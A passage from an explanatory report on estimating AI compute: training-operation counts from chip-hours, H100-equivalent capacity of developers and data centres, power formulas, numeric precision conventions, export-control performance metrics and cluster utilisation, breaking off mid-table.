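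An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16% too high. Assuming 50% would have given an estimate 45% too high, outside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows companies. The method would have been less accurate for the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Meta reported 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model. If Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation rates are 25% and 14%. For the smallest model, assuming 40% would have given almost three times the operation count.

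### How wrong an estimate can be

The errors in a chip-time estimate multiply. If the estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run are each 20% too high, the total is 44% too high, even with the correct utilisation rate. Epoch AI's three confidence labels reflect how many of the inputs are known.

| Label | Largest error either way | What is typically missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Nothing, or only the utilisation |
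| Likely | Factor of 10 | Another fact as well, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The amount of hardware and the training time |

Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" even when it has to guess the utilisation, because 30% and 50% differ by a factor of only 1.7. Beam shows that this can be slightly too optimistic, since a guess of 40% would have been wrong by a factor of 3.1.

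MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model on one V100 for a week, but they left out two details of the calculations: the number format and whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. These details could change the result by a factor of four. When the uncertainty about utilisation is included, the result could vary by a factor of almost seven, which is too much for the "confident" label but within the range for "likely".

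### Where the GPT-4 figure comes from

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its report on the model for competitive and safety reasons, according to a passage quoted on the reference page *GPT 4*. Epoch AI therefore relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. It calls the resulting estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP "speculative" in its notes and "low-precision" in its list of the largest models. In December 2025, Lee still used a training time of 90 to 100 days, the same as SemiAnalysis gave in 2023.

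The reports disagree about the number of chips. SemiAnalysis's figure of about 20,000 A100s would require a utilisation of about 42% to reach 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Another version of the leaked details, which circulated online, gives about 25,000 A100s and an MFU of 32% to 36%, and partly blames the low rate on failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

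25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This may not confirm the total, because the MFU may have been calculated from it. Dividing 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP by the number of operations 25,000 A100s could perform at peak speed gives 35% for 90 days and 32% for 100 days, almost exactly the reported range. The total could have come from an operation count. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* gives about 13 trillion training tokens, for which 6ND equals about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP if the model has about 276 billion active parameters. In that case, the chip-time calculation would show only that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another.

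If the leaked details are accurate, 20,000 to 25,000 chips ran for 90 to 100 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. All of that range is above the European Union's threshold. But the details could be wrong, and allowing for an error of a factor of 31 either way gives a far wider range, from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

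## Counting installed capacity in H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Operation counts and chip-hours describe a particular training run, so outsiders can seldom estimate either before the developer announces the model. The hardware is visible much earlier. Chip makers report their sales every quarter, and builders need permits and power connections. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can photograph them throughout. Analysts can therefore estimate a company's computing capacity long before it decides how to use the chips.

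To express capacity in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. In the example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (The comparison uses 8-bit speeds where the chip supports them.)

Counting chips without converting them to H100-equivalents can hide much of the growth in capacity. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are faster, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

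### From company accounts to chips

NVIDIA publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware each quarter but doesn't regularly say how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI estimates these numbers by splitting the revenue among the types, mostly based on NVIDIA's comments to investors, and dividing each amount by an estimated price per chip.

For example, NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, a slower chip it designed for China, in spring 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the average price that year was $10,000 to $13,000. At $11,400 each, NVIDIA sold about 404,000 chips. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100s, so they add only about 60,000 H100-equivalents. The uncertainty in price alone means the number of chips could be anywhere from 354,000 to 460,000.

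NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, but its overestimate for the older generation partly offsets this. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100s, the model's total is 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.6 million that Huang's numbers imply.

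The evidence is weaker for other designers. Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and works out a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a figure from Amazon for Trainium chips and on outside analysts' estimates for Huawei's chips.

Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. Even a short delay matters when a fleet is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the AI chip capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was in operation.

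### Announcements, satellite images and permits

Sales figures show how many chips exist but not where they are. Some owners reveal this themselves. Meta announced in late 2024 that it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, disclosed the chip types and numbers at its Colossus sites. These announcements can be precise, but companies choose which sites to publicise.

For most large sites, Epoch AI estimates the power capacity from satellite images, permits and public statements, then works out how many chips that power could run. In September 2026 its data centre explorer covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. One of them is the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, where Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips provided 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

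According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI computing capacity.

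### The power formula

The power a site needs depends on its chips and on everything that supports them:

power = chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × PUE

Server overhead covers the other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

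By March 2025, the original Colossus had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version with more memory. Both have a rated power of 700 watts. With a server overhead of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.10, the site needs:

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

The chips account for only 140 MW of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at about 300 MW. The overhead factor of 2.03 is also close to that in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which gives 1,275 watts per chip for a standard H100 server and typically adds 14% for other computing equipment. That comes to 1,453 watts, or 2.08 times the chip's rated power.

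Outsiders more often need to use the formula in reverse, to estimate the number of chips from a site's power. If an analyst knows only that a site draws 313 MW, dividing that by 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 gives 200,000 H100s again, but other assumptions lead to very different answers. The table changes one assumption at a time and uses Epoch AI's power figures for the other chips.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents at 313 MW |
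| --- | --- |
| H100s, server overhead 2.03, PUE 1.10 | 200,000 |
| The 313 MW covers computing equipment only | 220,000 |
| PUE of 1.7 | 129,000 |
| Other equipment adds nothing to the servers' power | 223,000 |
| Other equipment adds 35% to the servers' power | 165,000 |
| A100s instead of H100s | 97,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2s instead of H100s | 214,000 |
| NVIDIA GB200s instead of H100s | 344,000 |

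The type of chip matters most. A site full of GB200s has about 3.5 times the computing capacity of a site drawing the same power with A100s, which are two generations older. An analyst who sees a new building therefore has to find out which chips are going into it, or guess from the date. The calculation also assumes that the building is full. If a site has permission to draw 313 MW but has installed only half its servers, the estimate will be twice the true figure.

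### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a range

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It gave figures of 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for the end of 2024 and 1.9 for the end of 2025. OpenAI rents its chips, mostly from cloud companies that buy from NVIDIA. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that NVIDIA was selling at the time, allowing for the delay between when chips are sold and when they start running.

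Epoch AI has to measure the mix of chips by power. If NVIDIA sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000 watts each, the first type would account for 60% of the power, so Epoch AI would assign it 60 MW of every 100 MW that OpenAI added. It would then divide each type's power by its watts per chip to get the number of chips, and convert that number to H100-equivalents.

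Several of these inputs are uncertain, and Epoch AI gives each a range of plausible values:

- **What the gigawatts mean.** Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that OpenAI meant the power of the computing equipment. If OpenAI meant the whole site, the true computing power is lower by a PUE of somewhere between 1.1 and 1.7.
- **Rounding.** OpenAI appears to round to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each figure could be off by up to 50 MW.
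- **The delay.** A longer delay means that OpenAI had fewer of the efficient Blackwell chips by the end of 2025.
- **Other equipment.** It adds between nothing and 35% to the servers' power.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer program repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the result. Epoch AI reports the median and a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For the end of 2025, the median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The range is only as reliable as its inputs, some of which are guesses. If OpenAI did mean the power of whole sites, the estimate would be just over 1 million, below the bottom of the range.

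Epoch AI checks the estimate from power against OpenAI's spending, by dividing the annual rate of spending on cloud computing by the price of renting an H100-equivalent for a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. After adjusting for growth during the year, Epoch AI gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% below the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates are 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI stated its capacity at the end of each year, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a rate at a particular date.

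OpenAI's power grew about 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold because newer chips do more with each watt. A comparison in gigawatts therefore understates growth in computing capacity and can misrank companies that use different chips.

### What five developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates five American developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, including capacity for research, training and serving users.

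| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is too small to rely on. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company in the table appears to have used, but it also rents out chips and runs search, advertising and other services. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 46% of Google's operating capacity (range 32% to 67%) and says this estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Meta's AI development share is also hard to estimate, because the company uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

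The estimate for Anthropic starts from a figure of 1.4 GW in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The memo would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference, as could a large expansion late in the year. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure and used spending alone:

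$3.58 billion per year ÷ ($1.95 per hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

Cloud services make the boundaries between companies less clear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this could take up to about a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total, but it includes the equivalent capacity at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it.

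### World capacity and its growth

The count of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025 included NVIDIA's sales only up to 26 October. Epoch AI has since estimated that NVIDIA had sold over 13 million by the end of the year. NVIDIA accounts for a little over 60% of world capacity, which suggests a total of around 20 million. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reaches the same general conclusion, but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025.

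The chips in the count of 15 million would draw over 10 GW at their rated power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Their data centres would need more than 22 GW if they had the overheads assumed for Colossus.

Epoch AI found that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, by fitting a trend to the amount sold in each quarter up to late 2025. In a newer analysis from October 2026, it estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The older figure averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth since. Two years of growth at 3.3-fold a year gives an 11-fold increase, compared with a sixfold increase at 2.5-fold a year.

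### A dataset of AI supercomputers

Sales totals don't show how large individual clusters are or who runs them. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, using web searches, company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable models. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus that has AI chips and can support training large models.

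A system qualifies only if, when it first became operational, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The cut-off therefore rises over time. In early 2019 the leader was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 V100s, so a system needed about 280 V100s, which have the combined 16-bit speed of about 35 H100s. By March 2025, when Colossus led, a new system needed about 2,000 H100s.

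Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity, by comparing it with chip production and sales. It includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Its coverage of Google is poor. Google uses most of its TPUs itself and publishes little about where they are.

The dataset is therefore unsuitable for measuring total capacity, but it may be a reasonable guide to how capacity is distributed. In it, the United States has about 75% of capacity and China has 15%. The customs estimates of 72% and about 10% are fairly close, although they cover a different period and use different evidence. Shares for individual companies are less reliable, because some publicise their systems much more than others.

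### How much capacity goes to training

OpenAI's 2024 spending shows most clearly how a developer divides its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users.

Only a small part of the $5 billion went on the final runs that produced released models. The largest was probably GPT-4.5's. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour gives a cost of about $0.4 billion. The other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, probably add less than $0.1 billion, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. That gives the following approximate division:

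| Use of computing in 2024 | Spending | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, other research and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These figures are rough. They come from reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI spread the cost of its research computing over two years, which affects $1 billion of the total. But the main conclusion holds even at the top of every range, where GPT-4.5's final run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research and development total.

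In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and serving users, though the balance can shift quickly. An even split would leave roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of the year. Peak speed is a less complete measure of hardware capacity for serving users, because memory and the links between chips matter a lot. Epoch AI's newer index for serving users accounts for both. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by peak speed.

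The largest clusters can also be much bigger than a leading model requires. Colossus had about 12 times the peak speed of the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest known runs of 2024. But a developer can use most of a site for one model. A run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, would take all of Colossus about 67 days at 40% utilisation. In 100 days at the same rate, Colossus could perform about 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the upper limit for a run of that length.

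## Whether operations on different chips and at different precisions can be added

An H100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and two chips with the same peak speed can do very different amounts of useful work. Analysts set these differences aside when they add up chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and others to get 15 million H100-equivalents, or list 8-bit and 16-bit training runs together by training compute. They have several conventions for handling the differences, and the choice of convention can change a comparison between two chips by a factor of two.

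### Number formats

A format's exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and its digit bits determine how closely spaced the numbers are.

| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

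BF16 has about the same range as FP32 but is less precise. Between 1 and 2 it has only 128 values, compared with about 8 million in FP32. Training tolerates low precision better than a narrow range, because some gradients are so small that FP16 would round them to zero. In FP4 the only positive numbers are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Such a coarse format is usable only because small groups of numbers share a scaling factor, which multiplies every number in the group.

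Shorter numbers make a chip faster because the same memory and wiring can carry more of them, and because the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more fit on the chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA has used shorter numbers. Its first Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, each performed 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. The V100 chip has 640 of them and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Later generations added 8-bit formats and, in 2024, 4-bit floating-point numbers.

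The table gives dense peaks (without sparsity) in 10^12 operations per second. The figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, and those for the GB200 are rounded. A dash means the chip's Tensor Cores do not support the format.

| Format | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200, per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 80 |
| 16-bit | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | – | 624 (integers only) | 1,979 | 5,000 |
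| 4-bit | – | 1,248 (integers only) | – | 10,000 |

Most of the jump in speed between 32 and 16 bits arises because the 32-bit speeds are for a chip's ordinary circuits, while the others are for its Tensor Cores. From 16 bits down, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

Sparsity also doubles the stated speed, so readers can easily mistake a sparse figure for a dense one in a shorter format. The H100's peak is 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for both sparse 16-bit matrices and dense 8-bit ones. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure makes the first chip look twice as fast as it is. Companies can sometimes use sparsity to run a finished model, but Construction Physics notes that they first have to prune it by removing some of its connections.

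### Four conventions

In its database of models, Epoch AI counts every operation as one, whatever the format, and counts integer operations for older models that relied on them. The European Commission also counts all operations equally. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends the same because the Forum considers the number of operations the main driver of a model's capabilities. Under this convention, a developer can't get below a legal threshold by switching to shorter numbers. However, the total is less useful for estimating how much hardware the training needed, since the same number of operations can take half as long at 8 bits.

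Pilz and colleagues compared supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, when developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and began to use 8 bits. They based their trends on speeds at 16-bit precision, which 92% of the systems support. Using each system's highest speed would have overstated the performance of some systems from the early 2020s, which supported 8-bit arithmetic before it was common in training. It would also have built into their forecasts the assumption that developers will keep moving to shorter formats. They also reported trends in the highest speeds, which mostly agree with the 16-bit trends.

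Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds by default, so Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 × 10^12 operations per second, counts as 0.66 of an H100. This is reasonable for measuring total capacity, because companies also use their fleets to serve users and can run many finished models at 8 bits. But the owners may not actually use 8-bit arithmetic.

American export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as:

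TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in 10^12) × bits per number

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts, and only dense speeds are allowed. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 × 10^12 operations per second at 8 bits or 300 × 10^12 at 16 bits. When halving the bits doubles the speed, both formats give the same score, so supporting shorter numbers doesn't change a chip's TPP. The A100 performs 312 × 10^12 operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, just above the threshold. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, performs 296 × 10^12 at 8 bits and scores 2,368, just below a lower limit of 2,400 in the same rule.

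An earlier American export formula also included operations on short numbers. Officials concluded that it had not kept up with changes in computer design and did not distinguish cheap commodity machines from specialised ones, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The replacement counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which makes it a poor measure of AI chips.

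Comparing a V100 with an H100 shows how much the convention can matter. Speeds are again in 10^12 operations per second.

| Convention | V100 | H100 | H100 ÷ V100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All operations equal, both chips training at 16 bits | 125 | 989 | 7.9 |
| All operations equal, H100 training at 8 bits | 125 | 1,979 | 15.8 |
| 16-bit peak | 125 | 989 | 7.9 |
| Highest peak at 32, 16 or 8 bits | 125 | 1,979 | 15.8 |
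| H100-equivalents | 0.063 | 1 | 15.8 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 15,832 | 7.9 |

The V100's Tensor Cores don't support 8-bit numbers, so the H100-equivalent figure uses the V100's 16-bit speed. The choice of precision also changes comparisons between whole supercomputers by a factor of two. Colossus has about 57 times the peak speed of Summit, the leading machine of early 2019, if both run at 16 bits, but about 115 times if each runs at whichever precision is fastest for it.

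The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds matters much less for newer chips. At both precisions, an H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100, and a GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Totals made up mostly of these chips would therefore hardly change if Epoch AI switched from 8-bit to 16-bit speeds. Four-bit arithmetic could make the choice of precision matter again. NVIDIA's GB300 has a dense 4-bit peak of about 15,000 × 10^12 FLOP/s, three times its 8-bit peak, so it equals 3.8 H100s by TPP but only 2.5 by 8-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that mixing formats also distorts estimates of progress. Comparing older chips' 16-bit speeds with newer chips' 4-bit speeds gives nearly twice the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues find.

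### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 mostly with 8-bit arithmetic. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed at 16 and 8 bits but slower links between chips. The main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

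6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training, including about 2.66 million for the main run. During the main run, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak or 1.9 × 10^25 at their 8-bit peak. Utilisation was about 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Neither percentage is quite right, because the chips used both formats. They performed most matrix products at 8 bits, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists several parts of the model that stayed at higher precision, including attention, the output layer and the step that chooses which experts process each token. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, whereas assuming six operations per parameter gives 222 billion. Attention probably accounts for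 most of the difference. If the chips performed the extra 28 billion operations at 16 bits and the rest at 8 bits, each token would have needed 0.14 milliseconds of chip time at peak speed. Each token took 0.65 milliseconds, so utilisation would be about 22%.

An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak would have estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, about 15% too high. Using 40% of the 8-bit peak instead, because DeepSeek trained at 8 bits, would have given 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the operation count.

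Lockwood notes in *Low precision training* that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16. Training it took between 11 and 12 times as many operations and chip-hours as training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's chips therefore performed about as many operations per hour as Meta's, even though DeepSeek's main format has twice the peak speed of BF16. DeepSeek may still have gained from 8-bit arithmetic. Sending tokens to different experts takes a lot of communication, and the H800's links are slower than those of Meta's chips, so training at 16 bits might have taken considerably longer.

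Using 8-bit numbers also creates extra work that the 6ND formula leaves out. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers, or each block of 128 × 128, its own scaling factor so that one very large value would not make the others less accurate. Running totals kept at low precision also lose accuracy, so the chips regularly moved them to ordinary circuits and continued adding at 32 bits.

DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method by training two smaller models with it and again in BF16. The relative error against BF16 stayed below 0.25%, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's techniques. If 8-bit training produces nearly the same model from the same number of operations, it makes sense to count those operations equally when comparing models. But the result applies to DeepSeek's careful mixture of formats. Lockwood points out that engineers can't simply convert every parameter to 8 bits,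 because they have to find out which parts of the network can tolerate it and watch the training closely. Operations at 4 bits may turn out to be less useful for training, in which case they shouldn't be counted equally.

The numeric format used to train a model is often unknown. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify it for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many recent leading models were among the rest. Both 16-bit formats took about three years to reach half of the models it could classify. If 8-bit training spreads at the same pace, it could become standard by around 2028, and outsiders will have to guess which models already use it.

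### Memory and software

Peak speed assumes that numbers reach a chip's circuits as fast as the circuits can process them. This is a fairly good assumption for the large matrix products in training, where a chip reads a parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. It holds less well for generating text, because a model produces one token at a time for each user and the chip has to read all the active parameters for every token.

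A model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored at 8 bits, takes up 70 GB. For each token, an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters at 3,350 GB per second, but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. An H20 reads them in 17.5 milliseconds because its memory is faster, at 4,000 GB per second. Its arithmetic takes longer, about 0.5 milliseconds, but can happen during the reading. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48, although an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents.

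The H100 overtakes the H20 when serving many users at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. In this example, that happens at about 45 users, and with several hundred the H100 would approach its full advantage of almost seven to one. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read stored information about each user's earlier tokens, and sharing the parameters doesn't reduce this. Zhao and colleagues put this information at 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 5 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses it to 70 kilobytes per token.

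*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives actual speeds for DeepSeek's models. Each H800 chip processes about 4,026 tokens per second when reading prompts, excluding text already in storage, and 1,850 when generating answers. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is about 15% of the chip's 8-bit peak for reading and 7% for generating.

All four conventions treat NVIDIA's H200 as equal to the H100 because their peak speeds are the same. But the H200's memory is about 43% faster, which makes it considerably better at generating text. American export policy now takes memory into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 GB per second, and lists the H200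 as an example. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that memory speed matters for training too, because faster memory lets developers use chips more efficiently and train larger models.

Software can also reverse a ranking based on peak speed. AMD's MI300X has a dense 16-bit peak of 1,307 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 32% higher than the H100's. When SemiAnalysis tested both chips on large matrix multiplications in late 2024, the MI300X reached about 620 × 10^12 FLOP/s (47% of its stated peak) and the H100 about 720 × 10^12 (73%). AMD has had time to improve its software since, so the gap may have narrowed, but a chip's H100-equivalent rating doesn't change with the quality of its software.

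### Would measured benchmarks be better?

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a particular model to a set level of quality. This avoids several problems with peak speeds, because entrants gain from 8-bit arithmetic only if the model still reaches the required quality, and the result reflects memory, software and the links between chips. If two companies submit results for the same model on the same number of chips, the ratio of their training times is a better comparison than the ratio of their peak speeds.

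Companies choose whether to take part in MLPerf and which systems to enter, and Pilz and colleagues concluded that it had too little data to reveal trends reliably. Entrants can also spend months tuning their software for the test models, while ordinary customers may not do the same for their own models. The ratio between two chips also depends on the task, as with the H20 and H100, so a training score would be a poor guide to a chip's performance when serving users. An analyst adding up the world's chips would have to pick one task as the standard and guess the results for every chip that nobody had entered. Peak speeds are less realistic, but manufacturers publish them for most chips.

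## How much of a cluster's peak speed becomes training work

A cluster of 100,000 chips does much less than 100,000 times the work of one chip. The chips exchange results many times in every training step, and they often wait for data, for their turn in the pipeline, for the slowest chip, or for the whole job to restart after a failure. SemiAnalysis measured about 720 × 10^12 FLOP/s on an H100 multiplying large matrices, but each H100 averaged about 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

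### One training step of Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta divided the work among 16,384 chips. As in the earlier example with 8,192 chips, each copy of the model was spread over 16 servers of eight chips, so this cluster held 128 copies. In each step, every copy processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, which makes 16.8 million tokens in all:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP

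Each chip's share is 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, which takes 6.2 seconds at 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s. (Counting attention as NVIDIA does would make it 6.8 seconds.)

The copies also have to combine their gradients. At 16 bits each, the gradients of 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB. Each of a copy's 128 chips exchanges only its own part of them, about 6.3 GB, over its own network link of 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB per second. In this exchange, called an all-reduce, a chip receives about two numbers for every number it holds, because partial sums have to travel between the chips and the finished sums have to come back. All the links work at once, so the exchange takes 2 × 6.3 ÷ 50, or about 0.25 seconds. If each copy had only one such link, the exchange would take about 32 seconds, five times as long as the rest of the step.

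Meta's actual exchange was somewhat larger. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chips added up gradients as 32-bit numbers to keep them accurate and sent back the updated parameters as 16-bit numbers. At full link speed, this exchange takes 0.38 seconds, and the chips can keep calculating for most of that time. It may take longer, because Meta's network ran at full speed within groups of 3,072 chips but had only one-seventh of that capacity between groups. Meta therefore arranged the work to keep traffic between groups low.

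Pipeline parallelism causes a longer delay, because servers sit idle at the start and end of each step. Chu and colleagues report that this idle time is 12% of the calculating time when each copy has as many passages as pipeline stages. This layout meets that condition, so the delay is about 0.65 seconds per step.

The exchanges that tensor parallelism requires within each server take at least half a second per step, given the model's width and NVLink's speed of 450 GB per second in each direction. The following breakdown is approximate:

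| Part of the step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic at 720 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 3.5 s |
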